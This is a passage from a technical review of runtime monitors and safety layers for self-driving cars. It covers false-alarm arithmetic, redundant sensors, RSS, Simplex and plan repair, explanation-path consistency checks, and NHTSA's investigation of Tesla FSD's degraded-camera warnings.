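The audit's finding doesn't directly contradict the SRP results. SRP predicts crashes and rule violations by a car driving in a simulator, while the audit replays recordings and mostly measures how far a plan departs from a person's. SRP also scores each token separately, whereas most of the audit's monitors use averaged or combined features. Most importantly, Liang and colleagues never compared SRP with a monitor trained on the car's motion, command and planned path together. Internal features can therefore beat several existing monitors, as they did in the SRP tests, but may add nothing to a strong monitor that doesn't use them,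 as the audit shows. Training that stronger monitor on SRP's crash labels, then adding the internal features, would show whether they improve its predictions for these controllers.

RiskMonitor falls between the two. Its AUROC was 0.824 with UniAD's tokens alone and rose to 0.903 when Xiong and colleagues added the planned path's position relative to the predicted paths of other road users. Dropout uncertainty reached only 0.640 on the same task. Adding the outputs clearly helped, but the researchers didn't train a version without tokens, so it is unclear how much the tokens contributed.

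### One failure in 100 hours

All of these tests contain far more failures than ordinary driving does. Suppose a monitor scores the controller ten times a second during 100 hours of ordinary driving, with one failure in that time and a two-second window before it. The monitor produces 3.6 million scores, of which 20 fall in the window. With 70% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, it flags 14 frames in the window and about 36,000 outside it, so only about one flagged frame in 2,600 falls in the window.

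Engineers can count each run of consecutive alarmed frames as one alarm. If the runs last a second on average, 36,000 frames become 3,600 alarms, or 36 an hour. If they last five seconds, there are about seven an hour. With one-second runs, the false-alarm rate would have to be 360 times lower, at about 0.003%, to produce only one false alarm every ten hours.

Grouping makes the alarms less annoying but doesn't make the monitor any better at telling failures from normal driving. If the software treats every alarm within ten seconds of the last one as part of the same event, a real warning that follows a false one produces no new alert. Lowering the threshold can even reduce the number of alarms, because neighbouring runs of flagged frames merge. A monitor that flags every frame has one alarm per drive and is useless. A persistence rule also delays the alarm. Waiting half a second would use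 up about a third of the warning time that SRP gave for the failures it caught.

Xiong and colleagues measured grouped alarms on 50 minutes of real recordings. They counted an alarm as false if no colliding plan occurred during it or in the next three seconds. When they allowed one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor caught between 34% and 54% of collision episodes, depending on the controller. Catching 71% to 84% of them required allowing a false alarm every 30 seconds. Failures were very common in this test, with the controllers' plans entering a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds. Fifty minutes is also too short to measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour.

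BATON has enough driving to test models at one false alarm an hour, though the task is to predict takeovers, not controller errors. At that rate, the best model caught 28% of takeovers when its inputs showed the driver starting to brake, accelerate or steer. When those inputs were removed and the recording ended a second before the driver acted, it caught at most 2%.

Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, already estimates the chance that it will soon disengage, and Wang and colleagues also tested this estimate. It scored 0.293 on average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all thresholds. Their own model scored 0.771, and guessing would score 0.122. The comparison covers only five test routes. Their model also had access to the driver's inputs, so much of its advantage may have come from recognising takeovers that had already begun.

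Monitors can be less selective when failures are common. Xiong and colleagues connected RiskMonitor to UniAD in a simulator where every scenario was designed to be dangerous. The car braked to a stop at the first alarm. Collisions fell from 64% of runs to 24% with RiskMonitor, and to 33% with a simple rule that checked whether the planned path overlapped with another road user's predicted path. The improvement depended heavily on how much time the car had to brake. With the better version of RiskMonitor, collisions with stationary objects fell from 37% to 1%, but collisions with oncoming vehicles fell only from 85% to 56%.

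This shows that an alarm can come early enough to prevent a crash, but not that the car could use the monitor on ordinary roads, because the scenarios didn't test whether the car would stop needlessly in safe traffic. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would cause needless stops many times an hour.

### New software and new kinds of failure

SRP, RiskMonitor and the audit all used controllers that stayed the same throughout, but production cars get software updates. An update can break a monitor even if the car drives exactly as before.

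Suppose one of the controller's internal numbers is high when another car is about to cut in, and the probe uses that number. After retraining, the controller may represent the same thing with a different internal number, even if it drives the same way. The probe would still use the old number, which may now represent something else or nothing at all, so engineers would have to refit the probe for each version of the controller.

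A monitor that uses the car's motion and planned path avoids this problem, because a position in metres means the same thing after an update. But the old failures may no longer be relevant. If the update fixes a tendency to cut corners, the monitor may keep raising alarms at corners the car now handles well and miss new errors the update has introduced. BATON can't show how serious this is, because every software version in its test data also appears in its training data.

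New roads seem to be less of a problem than new software. Liang and colleagues tested their probes on 220 new simulated routes and on 20 routes from another benchmark without retraining anything. AUROC ranged from 0.769 to 0.923. With the original thresholds, the false-alarm rate was 2.7% to 6.4% and event recall was 50% to 72%. These routes were still in the same simulator, with the same kinds of failure.

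New kinds of failure are harder to predict. TUM's researchers acknowledge that their system can recognise only the kinds of situation it has encountered before. SRP learned from collisions, traffic-rule violations and departures from the route. A drift across a line onto an empty shoulder may count as none of these, in which case the probe would not have been trained to warn of it. A useful test would be to leave one kind of failure out of the training data and see whether the monitor still caught it.

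After an update, engineers can rerun thousands of simulated routes and label the new version's crashes within days. Failures in real driving take longer to collect. At one failure per 100 hours, collecting 500 would take 50,000 hours of driving, or 500,000 if the update made failures ten times rarer.

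## Checking the controller against a second source

An independent check compares the controller's output with evidence the controller didn't use, or with a rule it didn't learn. Engineers can build one without recording past failures, and it may keep working after a software update. But it helps only if it fails at different times from the controller. If old lane lines cause the same error in both, their outputs match and there is no alarm.

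### How much a second detector adds

Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of failures, and the car raises an alarm if either one detects a failure. If their misses are independent, both will miss one failure in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). If they always miss the same failures, the second detector adds nothing, and the car still misses one in 100.

Two detectors with no parts in common can still miss the same failures. Suppose 2% of failures happen in low sun, where each detector misses half of them, and neither misses any at other times. Each detector then misses 1% of failures overall. Even if their misses in low sun are independent of each other, both miss a quarter of the low-sun failures, which is 0.5% of all failures, or 1 in 200. That is 50 times the 1 in 10,000 a designer would get by multiplying the two overall miss rates.

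A second detector also raises false alarms. The table assumes that each detector misses 1% of failures, has a 5% false-alarm rate, and makes its errors independently.

| When the car raises an alarm | Failures missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| A single detector triggers | 1% | 5% |
| Either of two triggers | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Both of two trigger | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| At least two of three trigger | 0.03% | 0.7% |

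If the detectors shared all their errors, every row would read 1% and 5%.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose the two-out-of-three rule and allow for partly shared errors by assuming that the chance of two subsystems failing together is at most c times the product of their separate chances. In the low-sun example, c is 50. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, the majority misses it with probability at most 3cp². Including false detections of danger doubles this limit to 6cp².

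Their target is one such error in a billion hours. With c = 1, the system could meet that target even if each subsystem missed a danger once in about 77,000 hours and falsely reported one equally often. They conclude that engineers need only about 100,000 hours of data to test each subsystem, instead of a billion hours to test the whole system.

Tests of that length can't measure c, which is the weak point. If c were 100, the error limit would be 100 times the target, but any two subsystems would still miss a danger together only about once in 60 million hours, so 100,000 hours of driving would almost certainly not reveal the problem. Evidence that c is low has to come from knowing how the subsystems fail.

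### A second sensor

Running the same network on two computers protects against a broken chip, but if one copy misreads an image, the other will misread it in the same way. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues write in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) that using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces these shared failures.

Radar and cameras are a good pair. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that radar works well in bad weather but can give false detections from irrelevant metal objects, while cameras are affected by bad weather but generally not by metal objects. They argue that cameras and lidar also make different errors in fog, although it affects both, because a camera tends to miss objects while lidar tends to report false ones when its beam reflects off particles in the air. This is less convincing in dense fog, which can also hide distant objects from lidar.

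A second sensor is more useful for catching a missed lorry than a wrong lane. Radar doesn't detect lane paint. Lidar can, because the paint reflects its beam strongly, but old paint may reflect it too, so the same markings could mislead both lidar and camera. Radar or lidar could still detect a barrier in the car's planned path, but cars that rely on cameras alone, as Teslas have since the company removed radar, lack that check.

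### A map or the car ahead

A detailed map records where the lanes were before the drive, so glare and worn paint during the drive don't affect it. How much it helps depends on how accurately the car knows its position. In the earlier example, old lines pulled the car 0.9 metres off-centre. Suppose the car measures its position on the map without using lane lines, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.3 metres. An alarm for any disagreement over 0.6 metres would catch the shift about 84% of the time and go off about 5% of the time when nothing was wrong. With a typical error of several metres, as in ordinary satellite positioning, the shift would be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

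Maps also go out of date, especially at roadworks. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose updating them from the cameras of many ordinary cars, which send in the positions of lane marks, kerbs, poles and traffic lights. A car then uses its own cameras to locate itself on the map. This is cheap, but the map and the car can then share errors. If the contributing cars mistook old lines for the lane, the map may contain the same mistake. Poles and kerbs are safer reference points than paint because roadworks crews are less likely to leave misleading ones behind.

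The path of the car ahead can serve as another source. In the Mountain View crash, comparing Autosteer's path with the path of the car ahead might have exposed the error in the second or two before the system stopped detecting that car. But the car ahead may change lanes or take an exit, so the software would have to determine which of the two had gone wrong. If both cars run the same driving software, they may follow the same wrong line, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the path is correct.

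### Physical plausibility

Some outputs are wrong whatever the scene looks like. A car following a curve of radius R at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R. At 30 m/s, a curve with a radius of 100 m requires 9 m/s², which is roughly the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. Software can therefore reject any path that requires much more than that.

This rule doesn't come from training data, so it can't repeat the controller's learned mistakes. But it catches few of them, because most wrong paths are easy to drive. Moving 0.9 metres sideways over five seconds, as a car might when it follows old lines, takes only about 0.14 m/s² of lateral acceleration. The temporal-consistency monitors, which compare each plan with the previous one, also catch abrupt errors, but they miss steady mistakes because both plans come from the same controller.

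### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A safety envelope is a set of limits on a car's distance, speed and acceleration, and software rejects any plan that would break them. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. No design can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can't stop them from hitting it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash.

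It formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on right of way when another driver fails to give it.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

For the first rule, the smallest safe gap behind another car is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula covers a worst case in which the front car brakes at rate B, while the rear car accelerates at rate a until it responds and then brakes at rate b. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

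Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The safe gap is 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.3, or about 39 metres. With a response time of one second, it grows to 60 metres. If the calculation allowed for the front car stopping instantly, the gap would be 95 metres even with the half-second response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this assumption would prevent traffic from flowing normally, and they want regulators to settle on reasonable values.

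When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. This works because the gap has to become unsafe before the cars can collide, and at that moment there is still just enough room for the required response. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule. The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than *B* or reverses. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind these rules, points out that the required response can also be unpleasant.

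The proof covers the car's decisions but not its perception. In one of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' examples, a car travelling at 30 metres per second approaches a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. The car has to brake at 3 m/s² or more if the vehicle is in its lane and there is no time to change lanes, but not if the vehicle is at the roadside. An error of five metres in the vehicle's position, about 3% of the distance, is enough to confuse the two cases.

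RSS also measures positions relative to the lane, so if the software has chosen the wrong lane, the envelope is in the wrong place. At Mountain View, the Tesla was about 25 metres behind the vehicle ahead at 103 km/h. With the values above and both vehicles at that speed, RSS would require about 36 metres. An RSS check that used Autopilot's own lane estimate would therefore have flagged the following distance, but probably not the turn into the gore.

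### Simplex

After a veto, something else has to drive the car. The Simplex architecture provides a backup. Engineers originally developed it to test new controllers safely on critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts as a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. In a car, it could work like this:

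1. The high-performance controller, which may be a learned one, proposes an action.
2. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the car safe after that action.
3. If it could, the car carries out the action. If not, the simple controller takes over.

The second step makes the monitor switch to the backup early enough. A backup that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop from 30 m/s, so a monitor that switches only when an obstacle is 50 metres away switches too late.

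Simplex is appealing because engineers have to verify only its simple parts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, recommends this kind of protection alongside testing because realistic learned systems still cannot be completely verified.

*Perception Simplex* (2022) applies the idea to obstacles that a learned driver fails to detect. Its safety layer uses a conventional lidar algorithm that is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, it would always detect an obstacle half a metre high within 40 metres. A car that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in that distance from about 69 km/h, so the guarantee of stopping in time would hold only up to that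 speed. If the learned driver misses an obstacle in the car's path, the safety layer stops the car and abandons the trip.

Bansal and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator, running each setup ten times. They simulated a missed obstacle by replaying the learned driver's actions from an empty road. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the learned driver alone crashed every time, while the car with the safety layer never crashed. With the obstacle beside the lane, the learned driver alone finished every run safely, but the safety layer stopped the car unnecessarily in nine of ten runs.

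The new version uses the learned driver's lane estimates to decide which obstacles are in the way. It finished seven of the ten runs in which an obstacle was beside the lane, and it still avoided every collision when the obstacle was in the lane.

Using learned outputs in a safety layer normally defeats the layer's purpose. Bansal and colleagues prove that the layer must not use anything upstream of the component it checks, since one fault could then corrupt both. They allow lane estimates because the obstacle detector doesn't depend on them, but the guarantee then holds only if those estimates are correct. They argue that a car with the wrong lane estimate is unsafe anyway. That is reasonable for a system that guards against missed obstacles, but it excludes the main failure discussed here. If the lane estimate is shifted, the safety layer might treat an obstacle directly ahead as being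 in the next lane and only release the accelerator.

The definition of independence has a gap, because it bars either function from feeding into the other but allows both to depend on the same earlier step. In this test, a single network produced the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same sensor data, so one cause could make both wrong. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles don't move.

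### Repairing a plan instead of stopping

Runtime enforcement changes a plan just enough to comply with a rule, which suits slight violations better than stopping does. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) expresses Chinese traffic laws as formulas and calculates the margin by which each planned path obeys them. For example, if the speed limit is 90 km/h and the plan peaks at 85, the margin is 5. When the margin falls below a chosen threshold, the software finds the first moment when this happens and changes whichever variable, such as speed or position, would improve the margin fastest.

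The method was tested on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, at simulated junctions where Apollo often broke traffic laws. The number of compliant runs out of 100 rose from 40 to 99 at one junction and from 18 to 96 at another. At a busy T-junction it rose only from 45 to 55, partly because Apollo's own stop command took priority over the repaired path. These are the best results from 13 thresholds tried on the same scenarios, so they are probably optimistic.

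A more cautious threshold can make the car drive worse. At the second junction, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 1.0 reduced the number of compliant runs from 96 to 35 and increased the share of plans the software changed from about 4% to 43%. Many of the extra changes were to plans that had been fine.

Sun and colleagues assume that the sensor data are accurate. *Argus* (2025) criticizes earlier methods that modify planned paths for making the same assumption, and adds that they are hard to transfer from Apollo to end-to-end controllers. Its system monitors end-to-end controllers for hazards and is designed to return the car to normal driving after intervening.

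### Rules cover only what engineers write down

A car that follows old lane markings into a closed lane may keep a safe distance from everything until it reaches the roadworks. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested this kind of failure on a simulated highway. The car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal within a fuel budget. They injected faulty commands, such as one that made the car skip a checkpoint. The table shows results from 108 runs per method.

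| Monitor | Mission faults detected | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
| Collision avoidance (ORCA) | 0% | 40% |
| Simplex, immediate safety only | 0% | 44% |
| Mission rules, current state only | 41% | 44% |
| Mission rules and safety, looking ahead | 59% | 73% |

The immediate-safety monitors detected none of the mission faults because they had no information about checkpoints, restricted areas or fuel. This follows almost directly from their design, but people could easily forget it when a carmaker says a car has a verified safety layer.

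The monitor in the fourth row detected 41% of the faults but did not increase the number of completed missions, because it often detected faults too late for the car to recover. The last monitor predicts the results of each command several steps ahead and rejects the command if it predicts that the mission would fail. With the prediction length that Tsai and Hariri recommend, it also rejected 8% of workable commands when there was no fault.

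Better detection alone wouldn't have prevented most of the remaining failures. In all 30 of them, the backup controller had taken over at some point but couldn't prevent the mission from failing, and 24 involved a breach of immediate safety.

### Comparing a model's explanation with its path

Some recent driving models write a short explanation of each planned path. Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from Nvidia, might write that it is changing lanes because the traffic ahead is slow, and then output a path for the next 6.4 seconds. If that path stays in the current lane, something has probably gone wrong. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested whether such mismatches could warn of unsafe driving.

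Researchers collected 150 explanations and paths in a simulator and judged them by hand. They counted an explanation as reliable if it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made logical sense. Fifty were unreliable, and 43 of those made claims that the camera images didn't support. Explanations were reliable in 61 of the 75 cases that involved keeping to a lane, but in only 16 of the 42 that involved changing lanes.

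Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 paths that matched (3%). A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, although the comparison includes only nine unsafe paths.

To automate the check, Yu and colleagues had AI models score how well each path matched its explanation. They evaluated the scoring models with F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so that 1 is perfect. When the models received only the path's coordinates, F1 was between 0.56 and 0.62. The models often mistook a bend in the road for a manoeuvre. In one case, Alpamayo planned to move left around a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved right. Relative to the lane's centre, the path went from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, which matched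 the explanation.

Adding lane positions from a detailed map raised F1 to between 0.65 and 0.82. A simpler program that matched phrases to movements scored 0.38. The best version caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged four of the 74 matching paths. It worked less well as a safety alarm. It flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones, so only 28% of its alarms were for unsafe paths.

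Speed is another problem, because Alpamayo replans ten times a second. Of the three map-based versions that Yu and colleagues timed, only the least accurate came close to keeping up, at about 0.1 seconds per check. The most accurate of the three took 3.75 seconds, enough time for the controller to make about 38 plans. They didn't time the version that scored 0.82. Checking less often might be enough, because successive plans overlap, but they left that question for later work.

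These results also depended on people first removing the unreliable explanations, which a car would have to do automatically. One person labelled most of the examples. The study covered one driving model in one simulator, with scenes chosen for variety, so its percentages don't estimate failure rates on ordinary roads. The alarms never controlled the car, so it is unknown whether acting on them would make driving safer.

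Even a perfect version of this check would miss plans that are consistent but unsafe. These made up two of the nine unsafe paths in the main test and five of 15 in a separate set of hazardous scenes. The explanation and the path come from the same model and the same camera images, so they can share an error. If Alpamayo mistook old lines for its lane, it could write that it was keeping to the lane and plan a path along the old lines. The map is a more independent source and might show that the car was off-centre. But the monitor compares the path with the connected route on the map that fits it best, so at a fork, a path that wrongly took the exit could still pass as lane keeping.

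## Warning of degraded cameras in production cars

Researchers usually test runtime monitors in simulators or on recordings, but one kind of self-monitoring, degradation detection, already runs in cars people own. It checks whether the car's sensors still have a clear enough view for driving. Low sun can wash out a camera's picture, and fog, dust or a dirty lens can hide the road. The check covers the camera's view, so it won't detect when a car follows old lane lines in clear weather.

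The most detailed public evidence on how well warnings of degraded cameras work comes from the US regulator NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Tesla Level 2 system.

### Noticing, judging and warning

To give the driver a useful warning, a degradation detector must identify poor visibility, determine that it is poor enough to matter, and issue the warning in time.

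Degraded cameras are hard to detect because the software's output is the same when it misses a lorry as when the road is empty. It has to rely on other signs of trouble, such as washed-out patches or lane lines that it detects only at close range. A camera can also have a poor view through a clean lens. In 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. According to Teslarati, Tesla said the cameras had failed to distinguish the lorry's white side from a bright sky. NHTSA asked Tesla at the time how the car determined that its sensor input was "compromised or degraded", and how it alerted the driver.

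How far a car's cameras need to see depends on its speed. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 90 metres to stop from 30 metres per second (108 km/h), but only about 43 metres from 20 metres per second (72 km/h). If its cameras can see 60 metres through fog, it can stop before hitting a stationary obstacle only at the lower speed. A detector therefore needs to estimate how far the cameras can see, because the label "foggy" isn't enough to determine whether the car can stop in time.

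A warning to a driver has to come even earlier. Suppose the driver takes three seconds to look up, understand the alert and start braking. At 30 metres per second, the car covers 90 metres in that time and another 75 while braking, so the alert has to come at least 165 metres before the obstacle, or 5.5 seconds at that speed. Cameras that can see only 60 metres in fog can't detect the obstacle at that distance, so the car has to warn the driver about the fog before it detects any obstacle.

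### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) cites four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian and another involved a reported injury. The investigation covered an estimated 2.41 million vehicles.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. According to CBT News, it took place in Rimrock, Arizona, where the Tesla struck a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her vehicle after an earlier rear-end collision. The Tesla's driver was struggling with the glare too. Relying on the driver as the fallback is weak in this situation because the low sun that blinds a camera may also blind the driver. In other cases, the driver may see well while a camera, mounted elsewhere and at a slightly different angle,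 does not, and the driver can learn of the problem only from an alert.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. The vehicle total rose at least partly because the investigation now includes 2025 and 2026 models. The total counts cars equipped with FSD, whether or not their cameras have ever failed to detect something.

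The alleged defect also changed. In 2024 it was a failure of the system's "engineering controls" to react appropriately to reduced visibility, which could include driving too fast in fog. By 2026 it was a failure of self-monitoring, in which the degradation detection system allegedly failed to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

NHTSA's central finding is that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions where the alert was missing or late. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A car that loses track of the vehicle ahead may then speed up, as happened at Mountain View.

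When an alert comes just before impact, the software may have detected the problem late, or detected it early and delayed the warning. NHTSA's summaries don't distinguish between these cases. They state that the available data "raise concerns", but don't declare a safety defect.

### An update that might have affected three crashes

Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. NHTSA does not say whether the report prompted the update. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

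Tesla's analysis, as NHTSA summarised it when closing the first phase, found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weaker claim than prevention, because an earlier alert would count as an effect even if the driver had no time to use it. The estimate implies that Tesla found no likely effect on the other six crashes. It gives some support to NHTSA's concern about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

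There may be more crashes than these nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. NHTSA was also examining six more recent incidents that might be related but aren't counted in the nine.

Even a complete list of crashes wouldn't show how often degradation detection fails. A foggy drive leaves no crash report if the system warns the driver in time, or if it gives no warning but an attentive driver brakes anyway. The nine crashes establish that the system can fail in ordinary kinds of bad visibility, but estimating a failure rate would require knowing how many times the cameras were degraded.

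### What an outsider would need to know

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which contains 24 numbered requests. Most of the document consists of questions rather than findings, but the questions are a good list of what anyone outside the company would need to judge a monitor like this one.

| Information NHTSA requested | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
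| Counts of true and false alarms, and of correct and missed non-alarms | How many degraded scenes the monitor catches, and its false-alarm rate |
| Alarm thresholds, with the dates and reasons for any changes | Whether Tesla accepted more missed warnings to get fewer false ones |
| Numbers of training and test examples with fog, glare or dust | Whether the results apply to the conditions in the crashes |
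| Greatest distances for detecting and classifying objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | Whether the car can stop within the distance it sees |
| Times from an obstruction coming into view to recognition, and from detection to an alert | How much of the driver's time the software uses up |
| Conditions that the system cannot recognise | Where it will fail silently |

The alarm counts and thresholds are for two pieces of software that NHTSA calls the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The letter doesn't explain how they differ. NHTSA also wants ten randomly selected examples of each condition that triggers them, and a definition of "regressions", a performance measure that Tesla uses often in its internal documents.

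The number of examples of each condition matters because a good overall figure can hide a bad result in one condition, as with calibration error. If 90% of the degraded test scenes were foggy, a monitor could miss most of the scenes with glare and still have a high detection rate.

The time intervals would show which step made a warning late. A car travelling at 30 metres per second reaches a dust cloud 200 metres ahead in about 6.7 seconds. If the software needs two seconds to recognise the dust and another second to issue an alert, the driver has about 3.7 seconds left before entering the cloud. Glare can give less notice. A car that comes round a bend into low sun may lose its view all at once, so it is already driving with a degraded camera while the software recognises the glare.

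NHTSA also asks which poor conditions the system detects but drives through anyway. Driving on may be reasonable in light mist, but it becomes dangerous if the software detects poor visibility but underestimates its effect. That failure would still count as a success in a simple tally of detections.

For each crash, NHTSA asks for the number of visibility alerts on that drive and the time between the last alert and the crash. It had already requested both figures in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). Both letters distinguish visual alerts, visual alerts with a sound, and alerts that the driver doesn't receive. If a crashed car had logged only the last kind, its software would have detected the problem without warning the driver. If it had logged nothing, the failure came before the alert stage, so a louder alert wouldn't have helped.

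### A yellow alert with no chime

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. In its July letter, NHTSA treats the change as fact and asks for the reasons, any measurements behind the decision, and any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. Neither Tesla's reasons nor the effect on safety is public.

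A milder alert could be sensible. Mist or a low sun may reduce the system's performance for long stretches while it can still drive, and drivers would learn to ignore a red warning that came with a chime every few minutes. Yellow could then mean caution, with red reserved for when the driver must take over immediately.

A silent message on a screen reaches only a driver who looks at the screen. A driver watching the road through fog may miss the message but at least knows about the fog. A driver looking at a phone will probably miss both the message and the fog. A sound would reach both drivers. A compromise would be to keep the early message silent and add a chime if visibility worsened or the car was moving too fast for the distance its cameras could see. That would work only if the software could judge these conditions reliably, and the crashes give reason to doubt that it can.

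NHTSA also asks about each alert's size, position, duration, loudness and triggering threshold, and whether drivers can dismiss it. Drivers' expectations may matter as much as the alert's design. NHTSA asks Tesla to assess the accuracy of 15 public statements, including a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believed that post would have less reason to treat a yellow message in fog as urgent.

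### Fewer false stops

If a car slows or brakes whenever its software detects poor visibility, false alarms are a hazard as well as an annoyance, because the driver behind may not expect it to brake on a clear road. NHTSA has asked Tesla to list every change since 1 April 2023 meant to reduce visibility-related false detections and needless braking. It also asked for the method, the alarm counts and any trade-off with missed detections for each change.

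The simplest way to reduce false braking is to raise the alarm threshold. In a hypothetical example, a low threshold catches 90 of 100 episodes of degraded vision and causes 50 needless slowdowns, while a higher one catches 70 and causes five. A carmaker might gradually move to the higher threshold without intending to weaken the monitor, because many customers would consider 45 fewer slowdowns an improvement. Few would notice the 20 lost warnings, since most stretches of fog contain no obstacles.

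Tesla may not have accepted more missed detections to reduce false alarms. More training examples or better labels, which NHTSA names as possible methods, can reduce both kinds of error. NHTSA's question doesn't establish that any update made the monitor less sensitive. Counting both kinds of error on the same recordings, with the monitor as it was before and after each update, would show whether one did.

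### The case for cameras alone

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. According to NHTSA, Tesla developed the degradation detection system as part of that change and sent it to existing and new cars as a software update. Without radar as a second source, the software has to infer degradation mostly from the cameras' own images.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that radar made the cars less safe. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which Musk wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise". Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would beat cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek says that high-resolution radar is now widely available. It also cites reports that Tesla's engineers tried to talk Musk out of removing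 radar, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras.

Musk's argument is better than it may first appear. Suppose a camera measures the distance to a car ahead with a typical error of 1 metre, a poor radar has a typical error of 5 metres, and the two errors are independent. Averaging them equally gives a typical error of about 2.5 metres, which is worse than the camera alone. Software can avoid this by weighting each sensor in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is its typical error, so that the camera gets 25 times as much weight as the radar. The combined error is then 0.98 metres, only about 2% less than the camera's own error.

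In glare the camera's error might grow to 20 metres. If the software keeps the old weights, the combined error is about 19 metres, and the radar adds almost nothing. If it adjusts the weights to the new conditions, the error falls to about 4.9 metres. The benefit of a second sensor therefore depends on recognising when the first has degraded, which is the task at issue in the investigation. A large disagreement between the two sensors would be one clue. Tesla uses only cameras, so its software does not have to weigh conflicting sensors, but it still has to recognise a bad picture and cannot use disagreement with radar to do so.

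During the first phase of the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA writes that the document "appears particularly relevant" to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using only cameras. It has asked for the related messages, test records and supporting reports. Electrek guesses that the document shows radar catching dangers that cameras miss. The title fits that guess but is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded, and the contents aren't public.

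### Direct photon counting

According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon-counting" technique was a breakthrough that eliminates camera degradation in glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description, the test results, and a list of the cars and software versions that use the technique.

The name suggests that the driving network receives the camera sensor's raw light measurements instead of a finished picture. If so, this could plausibly help by preserving small differences in brightness. A sensor might record brightness from 0 to 4,095 while the finished picture uses 0 to 255, so each picture level covers 16 sensor levels. Two patches of road measuring 3,200 and 3,212 would then both become 200, and the edge between them would disappear from the picture, but a network given the raw values could still detect it.

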